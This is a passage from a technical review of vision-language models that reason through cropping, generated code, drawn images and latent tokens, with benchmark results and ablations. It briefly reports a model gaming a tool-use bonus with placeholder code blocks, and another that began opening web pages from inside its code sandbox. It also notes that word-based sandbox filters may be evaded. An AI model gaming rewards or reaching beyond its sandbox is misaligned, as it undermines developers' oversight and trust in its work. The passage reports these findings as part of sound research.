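On OCRBench, another test of reading text, Thyme scored about two points lower than its base model. Zhang and colleagues had also trained Thyme on difficult high-resolution pictures that their annotators had labelled, so not every gain can be attributed to the code. They acknowledge that few pictures in the usual tests need rotation or more contrast.

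### DeepEyesV2 and web search

The original DeepEyes learned to crop without any worked examples. In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried the same approach with code, again on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but it failed. The model wrote faulty code at first and then stopped writing any. When given a bonus for using code, it began to write programs that ran, but later it wrote exactly one block per question, usually filled with placeholder comments.

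They therefore started with example solutions from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. They kept only those with a correct answer and error-free code, so none showed a recovery from a crash like the one in the snow example. Reinforcement learning then rewarded only the answer and its format.

On V\* Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 78.5% without tools but only 63.9% when Hong and colleagues gave it tools it hadn't learned to use. Training on the examples brought it back to 78.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 81.8%. The gains were larger on questions that require reasoning about charts (from 40.2% to 48.9%) and on the mathematics test MathVerse (from 45.6% to 52.7%).

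DeepEyesV2 can also search the web by text or by image, and each search returns five pages. To identify a flower, for instance, it can crop the picture to inspect the petals and then search for pages with similar pictures. Hong and colleagues also built RealX-Bench, a set of 300 questions that test perception, search and reasoning. They collected pictures and users' questions about them from the internet, and experts refined the questions and answers. DeepEyesV2 answered 28.3% correctly, compared with 22.3% for its base model with the same search tools, 46.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.0% for people.

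Reinforcement learning made the model use tools on fewer questions. Before this stage, it used them on most questions, whether or not they helped.

### Scientific images and unnecessary operations

In *S1-VL*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove unnecessary operations from the training examples themselves. Their 32-billion-parameter model starts from Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and specialises in scientific images. In one example, it fitted circles to the rings in an electron diffraction picture of steel, measured their radii and used Bragg's law to calculate the spacing of the atoms.

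Many of their training examples came from Thyme and a similar project, V-Thinker. Li, Xu and colleagues checked each example for six things:

- whether the code had the right format
- whether the reasoning supported the answer
- whether the returned images were blank
- whether the images matched the text about them
- whether the last image contained the evidence
- whether the model kept cropping the same region

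Some examples passed these checks even though the image operation did not help solve the problem. The researchers removed the operation and its image, kept the written reasoning, and used what remained as examples of answering without tools.

They then trained versions without each step, before any reinforcement learning. The scores are in per cent correct:

| Training examples | Medical images | Galaxy types | HR-Bench 4K |
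|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered, unnecessary operations removed | 58.4 | 42.5 | 85.0 |
| No filtering | 55.2 | 40.4 | 80.3 |
| Filtered, unnecessary operations left in | 51.4 | 34.7 | 84.0 |

Leaving the unnecessary operations in barely changed scores on HR-Bench, where looking closer often helps, but lowered them by seven to eight points on the two scientific tests. The model called tools when it didn't need them and placed its crops less well.

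The first reward for reinforcement learning gave the full efficiency score to any attempt with at most one tool call, and the model stopped using tools. The revised reward gives no efficiency score to attempts without a tool call and adds a bonus for making one. All else being equal, a correct answer with one tool call now gets 0.2 more than a correct answer with none, out of a maximum of 1. This works against the lesson of the edited examples, since it rewards the model for calling a tool even when the question doesn't need it. The finished model scored 93.5% on HR-Bench 8K, up from 77.0% for its base model, and 92.7% on V\* Bench, up from 86.9%.

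### A test that needs more than cropping

Because most tests of these models can reward cropping alone, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built *TIR-Bench*. It has 1,215 questions in 13 tasks, such as reading rotated text, solving mazes and reassembling jigsaws. They ran OpenAI's o3 with and without a code interpreter. These are some of the results from November 2025, and newer models may score higher:

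| Task | o3 without code | o3 with code |
|---|---|---|
| Find the odd characters in a grid | 4.0% | 64.0% |
| Read rotated text | 8.3% | 53.3% |
| Work out how far a picture is rotated | 33.3% | 77.3% |
| Geometry and other mathematics | 24.2% | 50.0% |
| Mazes | 29.2% | 42.5% |
| Questions about dark pictures | 28.0% | 42.0% |
| Find a small detail | 47.5% | 57.5% |
| Read an instrument | 17.5% | 21.3% |
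| Jigsaws (overlap with the solution) | 10.8% | 16.4% |
| Share of a picture that an object covers | 34.2% | 31.7% |
| All 13 tasks | 26.9% | 46.0% |

The best model without tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 28.9% overall. Code helped most where one simple operation solves most of the problem, such as turning a page upright. It didn't help o3 estimate how much of a picture an object covers. That calculation requires the object's outline, and Li and colleagues attribute the failure to o3's lack of a specialist model for outlining objects. Grok-4 answered 53.3% of these questions correctly without tools, so a model's direct estimate can be better than a calculation from a poor outline.

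DeepEyesV2, which had not trained on these tasks, scored 20.8% overall, compared with 16.0% for its base model. When Hong and colleagues gave it a ready-made rotation command for reading rotated text, its accuracy rose from 33.5% to 38.3%, although it used the command in only 15% of cases. A ready-made command can therefore help even a model that can write the same operation itself.

### Slow runs and unsafe code

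Writing code takes longer than writing the coordinates of a box. In one published example, Thyme used more than 20 lines of code to crop and enlarge a single sign, which a crop command can do with four coordinates. Long runs can also achieve little. Li and colleagues watched o3 work on a TIR-Bench jigsaw in ChatGPT. It compared pieces for about 55 rounds without a usable result, then tried to match their edges, and finally wrote a program that found the solution after more than 36,000 attempts.

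Thyme's sandbox stops any run after ten seconds. It also repairs indentation and adjusts crop boxes that extend beyond the picture. These repairs prevent crashes, but an adjusted box may show a different area from the one intended, and the model receives no error message.

*PyVision-RL* (2026), a later project that trains open models to write image-processing code, warns that the code could also damage files on the computer that runs it. Thyme's sandbox rejects programs that contain commands such as "remove" or "rename", but a program may be able to destroy a file without using a forbidden word. During reinforcement learning, DeepEyesV2 began to open web pages through its code, which none of its examples had done. The sandbox for S1-VL has no internet access, and the software deletes each session when the task ends.

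### Lost evidence and false precision

Some edits remove the evidence a question depends on. To examine a photograph of a retina, PyVision stretched the contrast of the red, green and blue values separately. This brings out faint structures but also changes the colours, so the result would not reliably show whether a spot is red or brown. Thresholding removes even more information by reducing every pixel to one of two values. The original picture stays in the context, but the model has to refer back to it to recover what an edit removed.

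A number from a program can look more reliable than it is. In another PyVision example, the code counts buildings in a satellite picture. It picks a brightness threshold automatically, smooths the bright areas and counts every connected patch of more than 1,000 pixels. It would count a pale car park as a building, count two touching houses as one and miss a dark roof, and the number it prints would show no sign of these errors.

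A calculation can be correct but answer the wrong question. Thyme once multiplied 9 by 0.5 to find one side of a triangle and got 4.5, which was the length of another side. In another example, it rotated an image of a formula by exactly 172 degrees. In a code comment, it attributed the angle to the file name, which didn't contain one. This may come from its training, because the model that wrote the rotation examples was given the correct angles.

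## Reasoning with generated images and hidden visual tokens

Crops and image-processing code start from pixels already in the file. Some questions call for a picture that doesn't exist yet, such as a jigsaw with the missing piece in place or a room seen from the opposite wall. Some researchers have trained models to draw such pictures as reasoning steps. Others let the model reason with latent visual tokens instead. These are hidden vectors that the model produces and reads back without turning them into words or pixels.

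### Drawing the missing view

A unified model can produce both text and images. BAGEL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, writes text one token at a time. To make an image, it starts with random noise and removes the noise in many small steps. The finished image goes into the context, and the model continues writing.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkMorph-SSL*, first tested whether BAGEL could reason with its own drawings without further training. On 500 spatial questions, it scored 47.4% when reasoning in text and 41.2% when forced to draw. Replacing its drawings with correct ones raised the score only to 42.0%, so BAGEL made little use of even correct drawings.

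They then trained it in two stages. The first uses about 271,000 examples that contain no question. Each begins with a picture that software has damaged, for instance by scrambling it like a jigsaw, removing its colour, rotating it or blanking out an area. The model describes the damaged picture, draws the original and describes the result. Nobody has to label the examples because the original picture is the correct answer.

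The second stage uses about 180,000 examples with questions. The model might combine several views of a room into a panorama, or draw the room from above, before it answers. Wherever possible, the answers come from camera positions or existing labels instead of another model's output.

In one test question, the last view faces a wooden wall and an earlier view shows a bottle. Three commercial models placed the bottle to the left or behind. The trained model drew a panorama that contained both the wall and the bottle, and correctly answered that the bottle was to the right.

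These are the average scores on 12 tests, in per cent:

| Questions about | BAGEL, direct answer | BAGEL, text reasoning | ThinkMorph-SSL |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible details (5 tests) | 50.4 | 51.4 | 61.2 |
| the layout of a visible scene (3 tests) | 56.2 | 64.7 | 68.9 |
| unseen views and changes (4 tests) | 36.4 | 25.4 | 43.3 |

Gu and colleagues report an average gain of 11.3 points over BAGEL with text reasoning. That baseline is weak in the last row, where many attempts ended without an answer. The gain there is 17.9 points over the baseline but 6.9 over direct answers. On four of the 12 tests, untrained BAGEL's direct answers were at least as good as the trained model's. The largest gain, from 34.7% to 60.4% on a test called MindCube, came on a kind of question that was also in the training data.

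Practising with damaged pictures seems to help. On three tests, it added an average of 6.5 points over the second stage alone. The order also matters, since on MindCube a model trained on both sets mixed together stayed near 57%, while one that practised with the damaged pictures first reached 66.6%.

Drawing is less suited to small details. ThinkMorph-SSL scored 68.1% on V* Bench, below the 71.2% that Gu and colleagues measured for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without image operations. A crop copies the letters on a distant sign from the original image, but a unified model has to generate them and may get them wrong. ThinkMorph-SSL took about 62 seconds per question, and nearly all of its computation was for generating images. Reusing calculations between the noise-removal steps cut the time to 21 seconds without lowering accuracy.

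### When the drawing and the text disagree

A generated picture can mislead the model that drew it. In one ThinkMorph-SSL failure, the model drew a panorama that left out a desk and its monitors and showed the same sofa twice, then gave the wrong direction. On a sample of multi-view test questions, attempts with a seriously flawed drawing were wrong 67.8% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the rest. The drawings may not explain the whole difference, because hard questions may cause both bad drawings and wrong answers.

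*Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a maze problem in which a model's text and images did not match. The model wrote a list of moves, then drew a path that departed from the list and ran through walls. It looked at this drawing, wrote that the path reached the end without hitting any walls, and gave a wrong answer.

They separate the two errors with three descriptions of the maze at step $i$: what the text told the model to draw ($\hat w_i$), what the picture shows ($w_i$), and what the next text reads from the picture ($\tilde w_i$). With $d$ as a measure of how much two descriptions differ, the total loss over $K$ drawings is:

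$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(\alpha\, d(\hat w_i, w_i) + \beta\, d(w_i, \tilde w_i)\bigr)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the weight of each kind of error. In practice, a vision-language model judges the differences.

The MoTiF training method starts with worked solutions to four kinds of puzzle. Li, Zhou and colleagues replaced a single picture in a solution with a wrong one, then had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite write text that pointed out the mistake and either continued from what the picture should have shown or called for a new drawing. They trained BAGEL on these examples but excluded the wrong pictures from the image loss so that it wouldn't learn to draw them. Reinforcement learning then improved the drawings. The model drew 16 pictures for the same instruction, and each earned a reward if the judge found that it matched. Neither stage rewarded the model for getting the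 final answer right.

They trained a separate model for each puzzle. The scores are in per cent correct:

| Puzzle | BAGEL | After learning to notice errors | After drawing rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) | 16.7 | 43.7 | 50.0 |
| Maze | 10.1 | 67.1 | 70.6 |
| Changing objects in a scene | 45.3 | 87.7 | 90.7 |
| Following a bouncing ball | 29.3 | 70.3 | 72.7 |

Most of the improvement came in the first stage, which also taught BAGEL how to solve these puzzles. The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same solutions without the wrong pictures, so we can't tell how much spotting errors contributed.

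The mismatch also remained common. After both stages, the drawings matched the instructions about 71% of the time, up from 65%, and the text's interpretation of the drawings was correct about 64% of the time, down from 66%. If these errors were independent, both steps would succeed in only 46% of cases, and a long puzzle needs many drawings.

### Mirage and the helper image

A picture of a maze contains thousands of pixels that are irrelevant to the route. *Machine Mental Imagery* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces Mirage, which uses a few vectors to represent the picture's content instead of generating the picture.

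At every step, a language model computes a hidden state, a vector that sums up what it has processed so far. Normally, the software turns this vector into a probability for each possible token, picks one, and feeds that token's own vector back in as the next input. Mirage can bypass the choice of a token:

1. The model writes ordinary text until it produces a special marker.
2. The software takes the hidden state and feeds it straight back in as the next input.
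3. The model computes a new hidden state from this input, and the software feeds that back too. By default this happens four times.
4. The model returns to ordinary text, with the four vectors still in its context.

To give these vectors some visual content, Yang, Yu and colleagues made a helper image for each training example. For a route-finding puzzle, it is the map with the correct route drawn in red arrows. For a jigsaw, it is the picture with a candidate piece beside it. The model converts the helper image into visual features, and the software averages them into $k$ target vectors $\hat e_1, \dots, \hat e_k$. The first training stage minimises:

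$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell_{\cos}(h_j, \hat e_j) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

Here $h_j$ is the model's hidden state at latent position $j$, and $\ell_{\cos}$ is smallest when the two vectors point in the same direction. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual penalty for giving the correct next word a low probability, and $\gamma$ is 0.1. During this stage, the context contains the target vectors instead of the model's own.

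The second stage drops the first loss term and puts the model's own vectors into the context. The remaining text loss still trains the latent tokens. Unlike the recurrent attention model, which sampled each location, Mirage generates latent tokens without random sampling, so backpropagation can pass the error in the later words back through the vectors.

On the route-finding puzzles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 47% when trained on written reasoning alone and 58% with Mirage's latent tokens. The score fell to 52% without the first training stage and 21% without the second. MVoT, which draws the map as it reasons, scored 11% when trained on the same 1,000 examples, though its developers had used nearly seven times as many.

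However, the written reasoning itself lowered accuracy. A model trained to answer directly scored 72%, and adding latent tokens raised this to 76%. When Yang, Yu and colleagues gave a trained model the actual helper image, it solved almost every puzzle, so Mirage's four vectors apparently captured only part of what the image shows.

### Latent Visual Reasoning and the relevant region

*Latent Visual Reasoning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to create helper images, as Mirage requires, by taking its targets from the original picture. It uses the 438,000 questions and labelled boxes in the *Visual CoT* dataset, and the visual tokens inside each box become the targets. At 28 by 28 pixels per token, a street sign of 60 by 40 pixels would supply at least six targets.

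Their model, LVR, learns to reproduce these tokens between a start marker and an end marker, and then to write the answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T_y}\sum_{t=1}^{T_y}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, h_{1:T_v}) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T_v}\sum_{t=1}^{T_v}\lVert h_t - v_t\rVert^2$$

The first term is the text loss for an answer of $T_y$ tokens, where $y_t$ is the correct token at position $t$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, measures the squared distance between the hidden states $h_t$ and the $T_v$ visual tokens $v_t$ from the box. This distance depends on both the lengths and directions of the vectors, whereas Mirage's cosine loss depends only on their directions.

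LVR's targets are already in the model's context as part of the picture. LVR therefore can't add new detail, as a crop from a large file can. At best it repeats what the model has already received, perhaps making the important part easier to use.

Li, Sun and colleagues also had trouble getting the model to stop producing latent tokens, and found that a fixed number of steps worked best. When they trained it to predict the end marker, it produced no latent tokens at all. They also tried ending the sequence when a hidden state came close to a learned "end" vector, but V* Bench accuracy fell from 81.7% to 39.8% because the model often failed to stop.

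LVR scored 81.7% on V* Bench with eight latent tokens, compared with 78.5% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 79.1% for a version trained on the same data without latent tokens. LVR answered five more questions correctly than the version without latent tokens. The gap between these two models was wider on MMVP, a test of small visual differences, where LVR scored 71.7% and the other model scored 65.7%.

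### Reinforcement learning without a probability

GRPO's formula needs the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. A latent token has no probability because the model computes its vector directly instead of choosing a token from a list.

Li, Sun and colleagues work around this by recording the latent tokens during each rollout and putting them back in the same places when they calculate the probabilities of the words. Training then adjusts only the text directly, and the latent tokens change as a side effect. A reward for producing both markers keeps the model from going back to text alone, much as DeepEyes needed a bonus to keep cropping. On V* Bench, this training improved a 3-billion-parameter LVR by at most 1.5 points.

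Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, give the latent tokens a substitute probability. They treat the recorded vector $h^{\text{old}}$ as if the model had drawn it from a Gaussian distribution centred on the vector $h^{\theta}$ that it would produce now. The ratio that GRPO needs becomes:

$$\rho = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h^{\text{old}} - h^{\theta}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly the ratio falls with distance. The ratio is 1 for identical vectors and 0.61 for vectors a distance $\sigma$ apart. After a successful rollout, training raises the ratio, which pulls the new vector towards the recorded one.

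The recorded vectors contain no random variation, unlike the recurrent attention model's glimpses. At the first update after a rollout, the old and new vectors are the same, so the slope of the formula is zero and it has no effect. Once other parts of the training have moved the vectors, the formula can only pull them back towards their recorded values after a success.

Before reinforcement learning, Monet goes through three stages of supervised training on 125,000 examples, most of which use crops as helper images. In the first stage, the model learns to reason with the helper images in its context. In the second stage, only the latent tokens can access the helper image, so its content has to pass through them to reach the text. The loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 2\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}$ compares the hidden states at important words with those of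 a copy of the model that has the helper image. In the third stage, the model learns to produce the same latent tokens without the helper image, with the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + 2\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}$.

| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | V* Bench | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4% | 63.8% |
| Same examples without latent tokens | 81.7% | 61.6% |
| Same examples, then GRPO, without latent tokens | 78.5% | 66.8% |
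| Monet's three stages | 82.2% | 66.0% |
| Monet's three stages, then GRPO | 80.1% | 64.8% |
| Monet's three stages, then the Gaussian method | 83.3% | 68.0% |

The Gaussian method beat GRPO on both tests. But Wang and colleagues chose the best of four latent lengths at test time, and the full method scored less than two points higher than the better of the two versions without latent tokens on each test.

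### Replacing the latent tokens

If latent tokens carry evidence, replacing them with something meaningless should change the answers. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced every latent token in Monet with the same fixed vector. Accuracy rose from 82.7% to 83.3% on V* Bench and fell from 71.1% to 70.1% on HR-Bench 4K. Replacing Mirage's latent tokens with random noise lowered its accuracy on a route-finding test from 77.0% to 76.2%.

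Replacing Mirage's latent tokens with vectors close to zero lowered its accuracy to 35.5%, but it also made the model repeat itself. An unfamiliar input can disrupt a model even if the input it replaced carried no useful information, so this drop is weak evidence of what the latent tokens contained.

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, tested Monet, LVR and two related models, ILVR and LanteRn. Besides using noise, they closed the latent passage as soon as it opened, so the model went straight back to text. They also supplied the correct vectors, computed from the region that contains the answer. On questions from *Visual CoT*, the scores in per cent were:

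| Latent tokens | ILVR | LVR | LanteRn | Monet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 62 | 73 | 83 | 83 |
| Random noise | 61 | 74 | 82 | 82 |
| None | 60 | 78 | 82 | 83 |
| Correct vectors | 63 | 77 | 83 | 86 |

Even the correct vectors barely helped, which Viveiros and colleagues attribute to the training data. When the target is a region of a picture the model already has, the model can learn to answer from the picture and ignore the latent tokens.

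They tested this explanation by training LanteRn on pictures with the relevant region blacked out, so that only the latent tokens contained the evidence. The model scored 75% with correct vectors and 59% with noise. They also trained it on puzzles about rotating Tetris-like shapes, where a helper image showed the rotation. It scored 86% with correct vectors, but with noise it scored 26%, about the same as guessing. So a model can learn to depend on latent tokens.

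But LanteRn solved only 33% of the rotation puzzles when it used the latent tokens it produced itself. Its vectors were nearly identical from one puzzle to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. They were more similar to each other than to the correct vectors. Li, Chen and colleagues found the same problem in Monet, LVR and Mirage, where the vectors became more alike as the models produced more latent tokens in a row.

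These results seem to conflict with those of Wang, Shi and colleagues, who found that Monet did worst on photographs when it produced no latent tokens. Li, Chen and colleagues changed what the tokens contained but not how many there were. Both findings could be true if the extra computation steps help regardless of what the tokens contain, although Monet did no worse on the *Visual CoT* questions when it skipped those steps.

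### A repaired version

Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning*, accept much of this criticism. They found that LVR's latent tokens changed little even when a change to the picture altered the correct answer. Their method, ReaLVR, adds a loss during reinforcement learning that applies to the latent tokens the model produces on its own:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ev}} = \sum_t w_t\,\max(m - g_t,\,0), \qquad g_t = \cos(z_t, p^+) - \max_{p^-}\cos(z_t, p^-)$$

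Here $z_t$ is a latent token, $p^+$ is the average of the visual tokens in the relevant region, and each $p^-$ is a similar average from an unrelated example. If a latent token has a similarity of 0.6 to the right region and 0.5 to the closest wrong one, the gap $g_t$ is 0.1. With a target margin $m$ of 0.3, the penalty is 0.2 times the weight $w_t$. The penalty discourages vectors that are the same for every picture, because such vectors can't be closer to the right region than to the wrong ones every time. The weight is larger for latent tokens that receive more attention from the correct answer than from the model's wrong answers.

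Xiao, Zhao and colleagues then replaced the eight latent tokens that received the most attention from the answer. The probability of the correct answer fell by 11 percentage points in ReaLVR and by 4 in LVR. The answer therefore depends more on the latent tokens in ReaLVR than in LVR, but a drop of 11 points will often leave the chosen answer unchanged.

ReaLVR averaged 63.7% on five tests with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with 60.4% for LVR after reinforcement learning and 62.9% for ILVR. It also outperformed LVR on larger models, by 1.1 points with Qwen3-VL-30B and on all three tests tried with a 235-billion-parameter version.

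*CALR* (2026) sets a stricter standard. The answer must rely on the latent tokens, and the tokens must also carry the reasoning that leads to it. ReaLVR's loss mainly addresses the first requirement. A latent token that resembles the right image region can supply evidence about a street sign, for example, without carrying any of the reasoning from that evidence to the answer.

### Speed and inspection

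Four to 16 latent tokens take up far less of the context than the 1,600 visual tokens of a 1,120-pixel crop, and the model doesn't have to wait for outside software. On V* Bench, Monet took roughly half as long as DeepEyes to answer.

Reasoning in text can be as fast as reasoning with hidden visual tokens. Li, Chen and colleagues replaced each helper image in Monet's training examples with a short text description and kept the best 17,000 examples. The resulting model, CapImagine, was about as fast as Monet on V* Bench and scored 85.9%, compared with 83.3% for Monet and 79.6% for a version of Monet trained on the same 17,000 examples. DeepEyes, which receives real crops, scored 90.0%.

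CapImagine's accuracy fell to 22.5% when another model rewrote its descriptions to support a wrong conclusion. This test is harsher than adding noise, because the new text points to a particular wrong answer, but it does show that the answer depends on the written steps.

A person can also read those steps, or see that a crop or drawing shows the wrong thing. A latent token is a long list of numbers that researchers can examine only indirectly. Li, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 new questions about the regions that Monet's latent tokens were supposed to describe. Monet answered 77% correctly with the original pictures, but with only the latent tokens it did worse than models that guessed from the question's text.

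## Whether the gains come from looking again, from resolution or from training

DeepEyes scores well above its base model on V* Bench, but the higher score alone doesn't show that its crops helped. A crop can help by supplying more pixels, so that a distant street sign is 60 pixels wide instead of 15. It can also direct the model to the sign by leaving out most of the street. Or training may have made the model better at questions about pictures in general, in which case it would also do better without cropping.

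To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one thing and keep the rest the same:

| Question | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Do extra pixels help? | whether the crop comes from the shrunken copy or the original file | the region and the number of tokens |
| Does the choice of region help? | whether the crop shows the right place or a random one | the size of the crop |
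| Does the tool help at test time? | whether the trained model can use it | the model's parameters |
| Does training help by itself? | whether the model had tools during training | the questions and the amount of training |
| Are crops a good use of tokens? | one large view, or a small view plus crops | the total number of tokens |

### New pixels or finer tokens

A crop can also help by spreading the same pixels over more visual tokens, as in the chart that Claude read correctly only after zooming. Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated this effect from the others. They collected 2,753 cases in which one of three open models answered wrongly from the first view but correctly after being given a crop of the right region from the original file. They excluded cases that a random crop of the same size also fixed. Then they tried simpler kinds of help.

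These are the shares of cases that each kind fixed on V* Bench and ZoomBench, another test of small details, when the first view had at most half of the original pixels:

| Help given | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the region's existing visual tokens | 4% | 9% | 8% |
| Blank out the rest of the picture | 23% | 38% | 32% |
| Crop the shrunken copy without enlarging it | 20% | 27% | 21% |
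| Crop the shrunken copy and enlarge it | 67% | 65% | 74% |
| Enlarge a random region instead | 1% | 2% | 2% |

In about two thirds of these cases, the model already had enough pixels but needed them spread over more tokens. Enlarging a random region instead of the right one fixed almost nothing.

New pixels mattered more when the first view was blurrier. When the first view had one-seventeenth of the original's pixels, a sign 60 pixels wide shrank to about 15. At that resolution, the models needed new pixels in 23% of cases on V* Bench, 41% on ZoomBench and 50% on TextVQA, which asks about writing in images. With a quarter of the original's pixels, the shares fell to 12%, 23% and 23%. These figures are upper limits, because some of the cases counted needed only a larger enlargement. Enlarging objects made them easier to recognise until they were 6 to 12 times as wide as in the first view,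 while enlarging writing stopped helping at about four times.

The two Qwen models answered 79 to 84% of V* Bench questions correctly when given the pictures at full size, and adding a crop raised their scores by another 11 to 15 points. That gain can't come from new pixels, because the models already had the full-size pictures.

Ge and colleagues took the crop regions from human labels, so their results show how much a crop helps once the right region is known. When the models chose regions themselves from the blurriest first view, their boxes covered the target in only 19 to 62% of questions. Ge and colleagues also excluded questions that the models answered correctly before the crop but incorrectly after it. There were 3 to 53 of these for each combination of model, test and resolution.

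### Changing the resolution and matching the tokens

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ViRA*, let Qwen3.5-9B find its own crops. They ran it with and without a zoom tool, and capped the first view and every crop at either 1 million pixels (1 MP) or the model's maximum of 16.8 MP. The results are in per cent correct:

| Test | 1 MP | 1 MP with zoom | 16.8 MP | 16.8 MP with zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
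| V* Bench | 74.9 | 83.8 | 82.2 | 90.6 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 64.9 | 76.9 | 83.2 | 82.5 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 60.2 | 70.6 | 79.2 | 77.1 |
| O3-Bench (charts and maps) | 27.2 | 34.5 | 53.3 | 45.2 |

On the last three tests, a sharper first view helped more than the tool did, and the tool no longer helped once the view was sharp. On O3-Bench, it then lowered the score by eight points. Much of what zooming adds at 1 MP on these tests is therefore probably detail that shrinking the pictures removed. On V* Bench, however, the tool added about as much at 16.8 MP as at 1 MP, even though the typical picture fits within 16.8 MP at full size. This agrees with the 11 to 15 points that Ge and colleagues measured.

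A sharper view also takes far more tokens, so a fair comparison has to count them. Lin and colleagues did this on their own test, ViRA-Bench, which has 762 sets of images. Each set has three copies of one 24 to 108 MP photograph, differing only in a single small object. In one set, a woman holds up a smartphone, a calculator or a TV remote. The model answers the same question about each copy separately, and a set counts as correct only if all three answers are right.

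| Qwen3.5-9B | Largest view | Tokens per set | Sets solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| without zoom | 16.8 MP | 49,000 | 12.2% |
| with zoom | 0.5 MP | 16,000 | 21.1% |
| with zoom | 4 MP | 45,000 | 34.4% |

At nearly the same number of tokens, the model with crops solved almost three times as many sets. It also did better with a third of the tokens. The token counts include the text the model wrote and everything it had to reread at each turn, so a long search raises the count.

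Lin and colleagues designed the test to require zooming. They kept only objects that are at most 13 pixels long in a 1 MP copy of the photograph, or about 53 pixels at 16.8 MP. The result therefore shows that crops can be a much better use of tokens when the evidence is tiny, but it may not hold in general.

Some comparisons at a "fixed budget" do not fix the total number of visual tokens. In *Zoom Where the Answer Looks* (2026), Qwen3-VL-2B averaged 39.5% on five tests with a single 98-token view and 50.2% with an added crop. The 98-token limit applied to each view, so the model received about twice as many visual tokens with the crop. Despite the extra tokens, its accuracy on charts fell from 57.0% to 55.0%.

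### Switching the tool off

The most direct test of a trained model's crops is to run the same model without them. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, did this with six open models. Five of them are shown here, with accuracy in per cent with tools, then without:

| Model | V* Bench | HR-Bench 8K | VisualProbe, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3 / 83.3 | 72.0 / 72.6 | 42.9 / 42.9 |
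| Thyme | 83.2 / 80.2 | 73.0 / 68.2 | 46.2 / 43.7 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 84.8 / 81.2 | 68.2 / 64.0 | 37.3 / 29.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1 / 84.2 | 79.5 / 75.7 | 48.6 / 36.9 |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8 / 82.3 | 73.2 / 67.4 | 55.0 / 33.7 |

DeepEyes gained nothing from its tool on these tests, while Mini-o3 gained 21 points on VisualProbe. Mini-o3's developers had trained it for long searches on similar pictures, which gave it more practice at finding hidden targets. Cropping can therefore add a lot, but it doesn't always explain a model's score.

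DeepEyes is more accurate than its base model even without its zoom tool, so training must have changed more than how it uses the tool. Zhao and colleagues found that its accuracy on V* Bench without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3% during training. They suspect that many of the training questions didn't require zooming.

### The MED study

Ma and colleagues followed this process through whole training runs in their MED (Measure–Explain–Diagnose) study, presented at ICML 2026. They trained two models to use a crop tool: Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no earlier training with one, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which had some. At 21 points from the start to the end of training, they tested each model with and without the tool on six benchmarks: V* Bench, the two versions of HR-Bench and the three levels of VisualProbe.

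They call the difference between the two scores the gap, $G$. To explain it, they sort the questions by whether the model answers them correctly without the tool, and then check what changes when the tool is available. Let $F$ be the questions it fails without the tool and $S$ those it gets right. A question can then contribute to the gap in four ways:

$$
\begin{aligned}
G ={}& P(F)\,P(\text{call}\mid F)\,P(\text{right}\mid \text{call},F) && \text{(call gain)}\\
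&+ P(F)\,P(\text{no call}\mid F)\,P(\text{right}\mid \text{no call},F) && \text{(schema gain)}\\
&- P(S)\,P(\text{call}\mid S)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid \text{call},S) && \text{(call harm)}\\
&- P(S)\,P(\text{no call}\mid S)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid \text{no call},S) && \text{(schema harm)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The schema is the description of the tool in the prompt. It can change an answer even if the model never calls the tool.

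Here is an invented example with 100 questions:

| Number of questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the tool | 60 | 70 |
| Call gain | +8 | +6 |
| Schema gain | +2 | +1 |
| Call harm | −3 | −1 |
| Schema harm | −1 | 0 |
| Right with the tool available | 66 | 76 |

Before training, the model fails 40 of 100 questions without the tool. Suppose it calls the tool on 25 of those 40 and gets eight right. The call gain is then 0.40 × 25/40 × 8/25 = 0.08, or eight points. During training, the scores with and without the tool both rise by ten points. The gap between them stays at six points because the tool does less harm but also corrects fewer mistakes.

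Ma and colleagues found much the same pattern in both models. Harm fell throughout training. The call gain rose early and then levelled off in Qwen2.5-VL, but declined in Qwen3-VL, partly because the models made fewer mistakes without tools, which left fewer for tool calls to correct.

To summarise a whole run, they calculate a tool share:

$$S_{\text{tool}} = \frac{\int |G(t)-G(0)|\,dt}{\int |A(t)-A(0)|\,dt + \int |G(t)-G(0)|\,dt}$$

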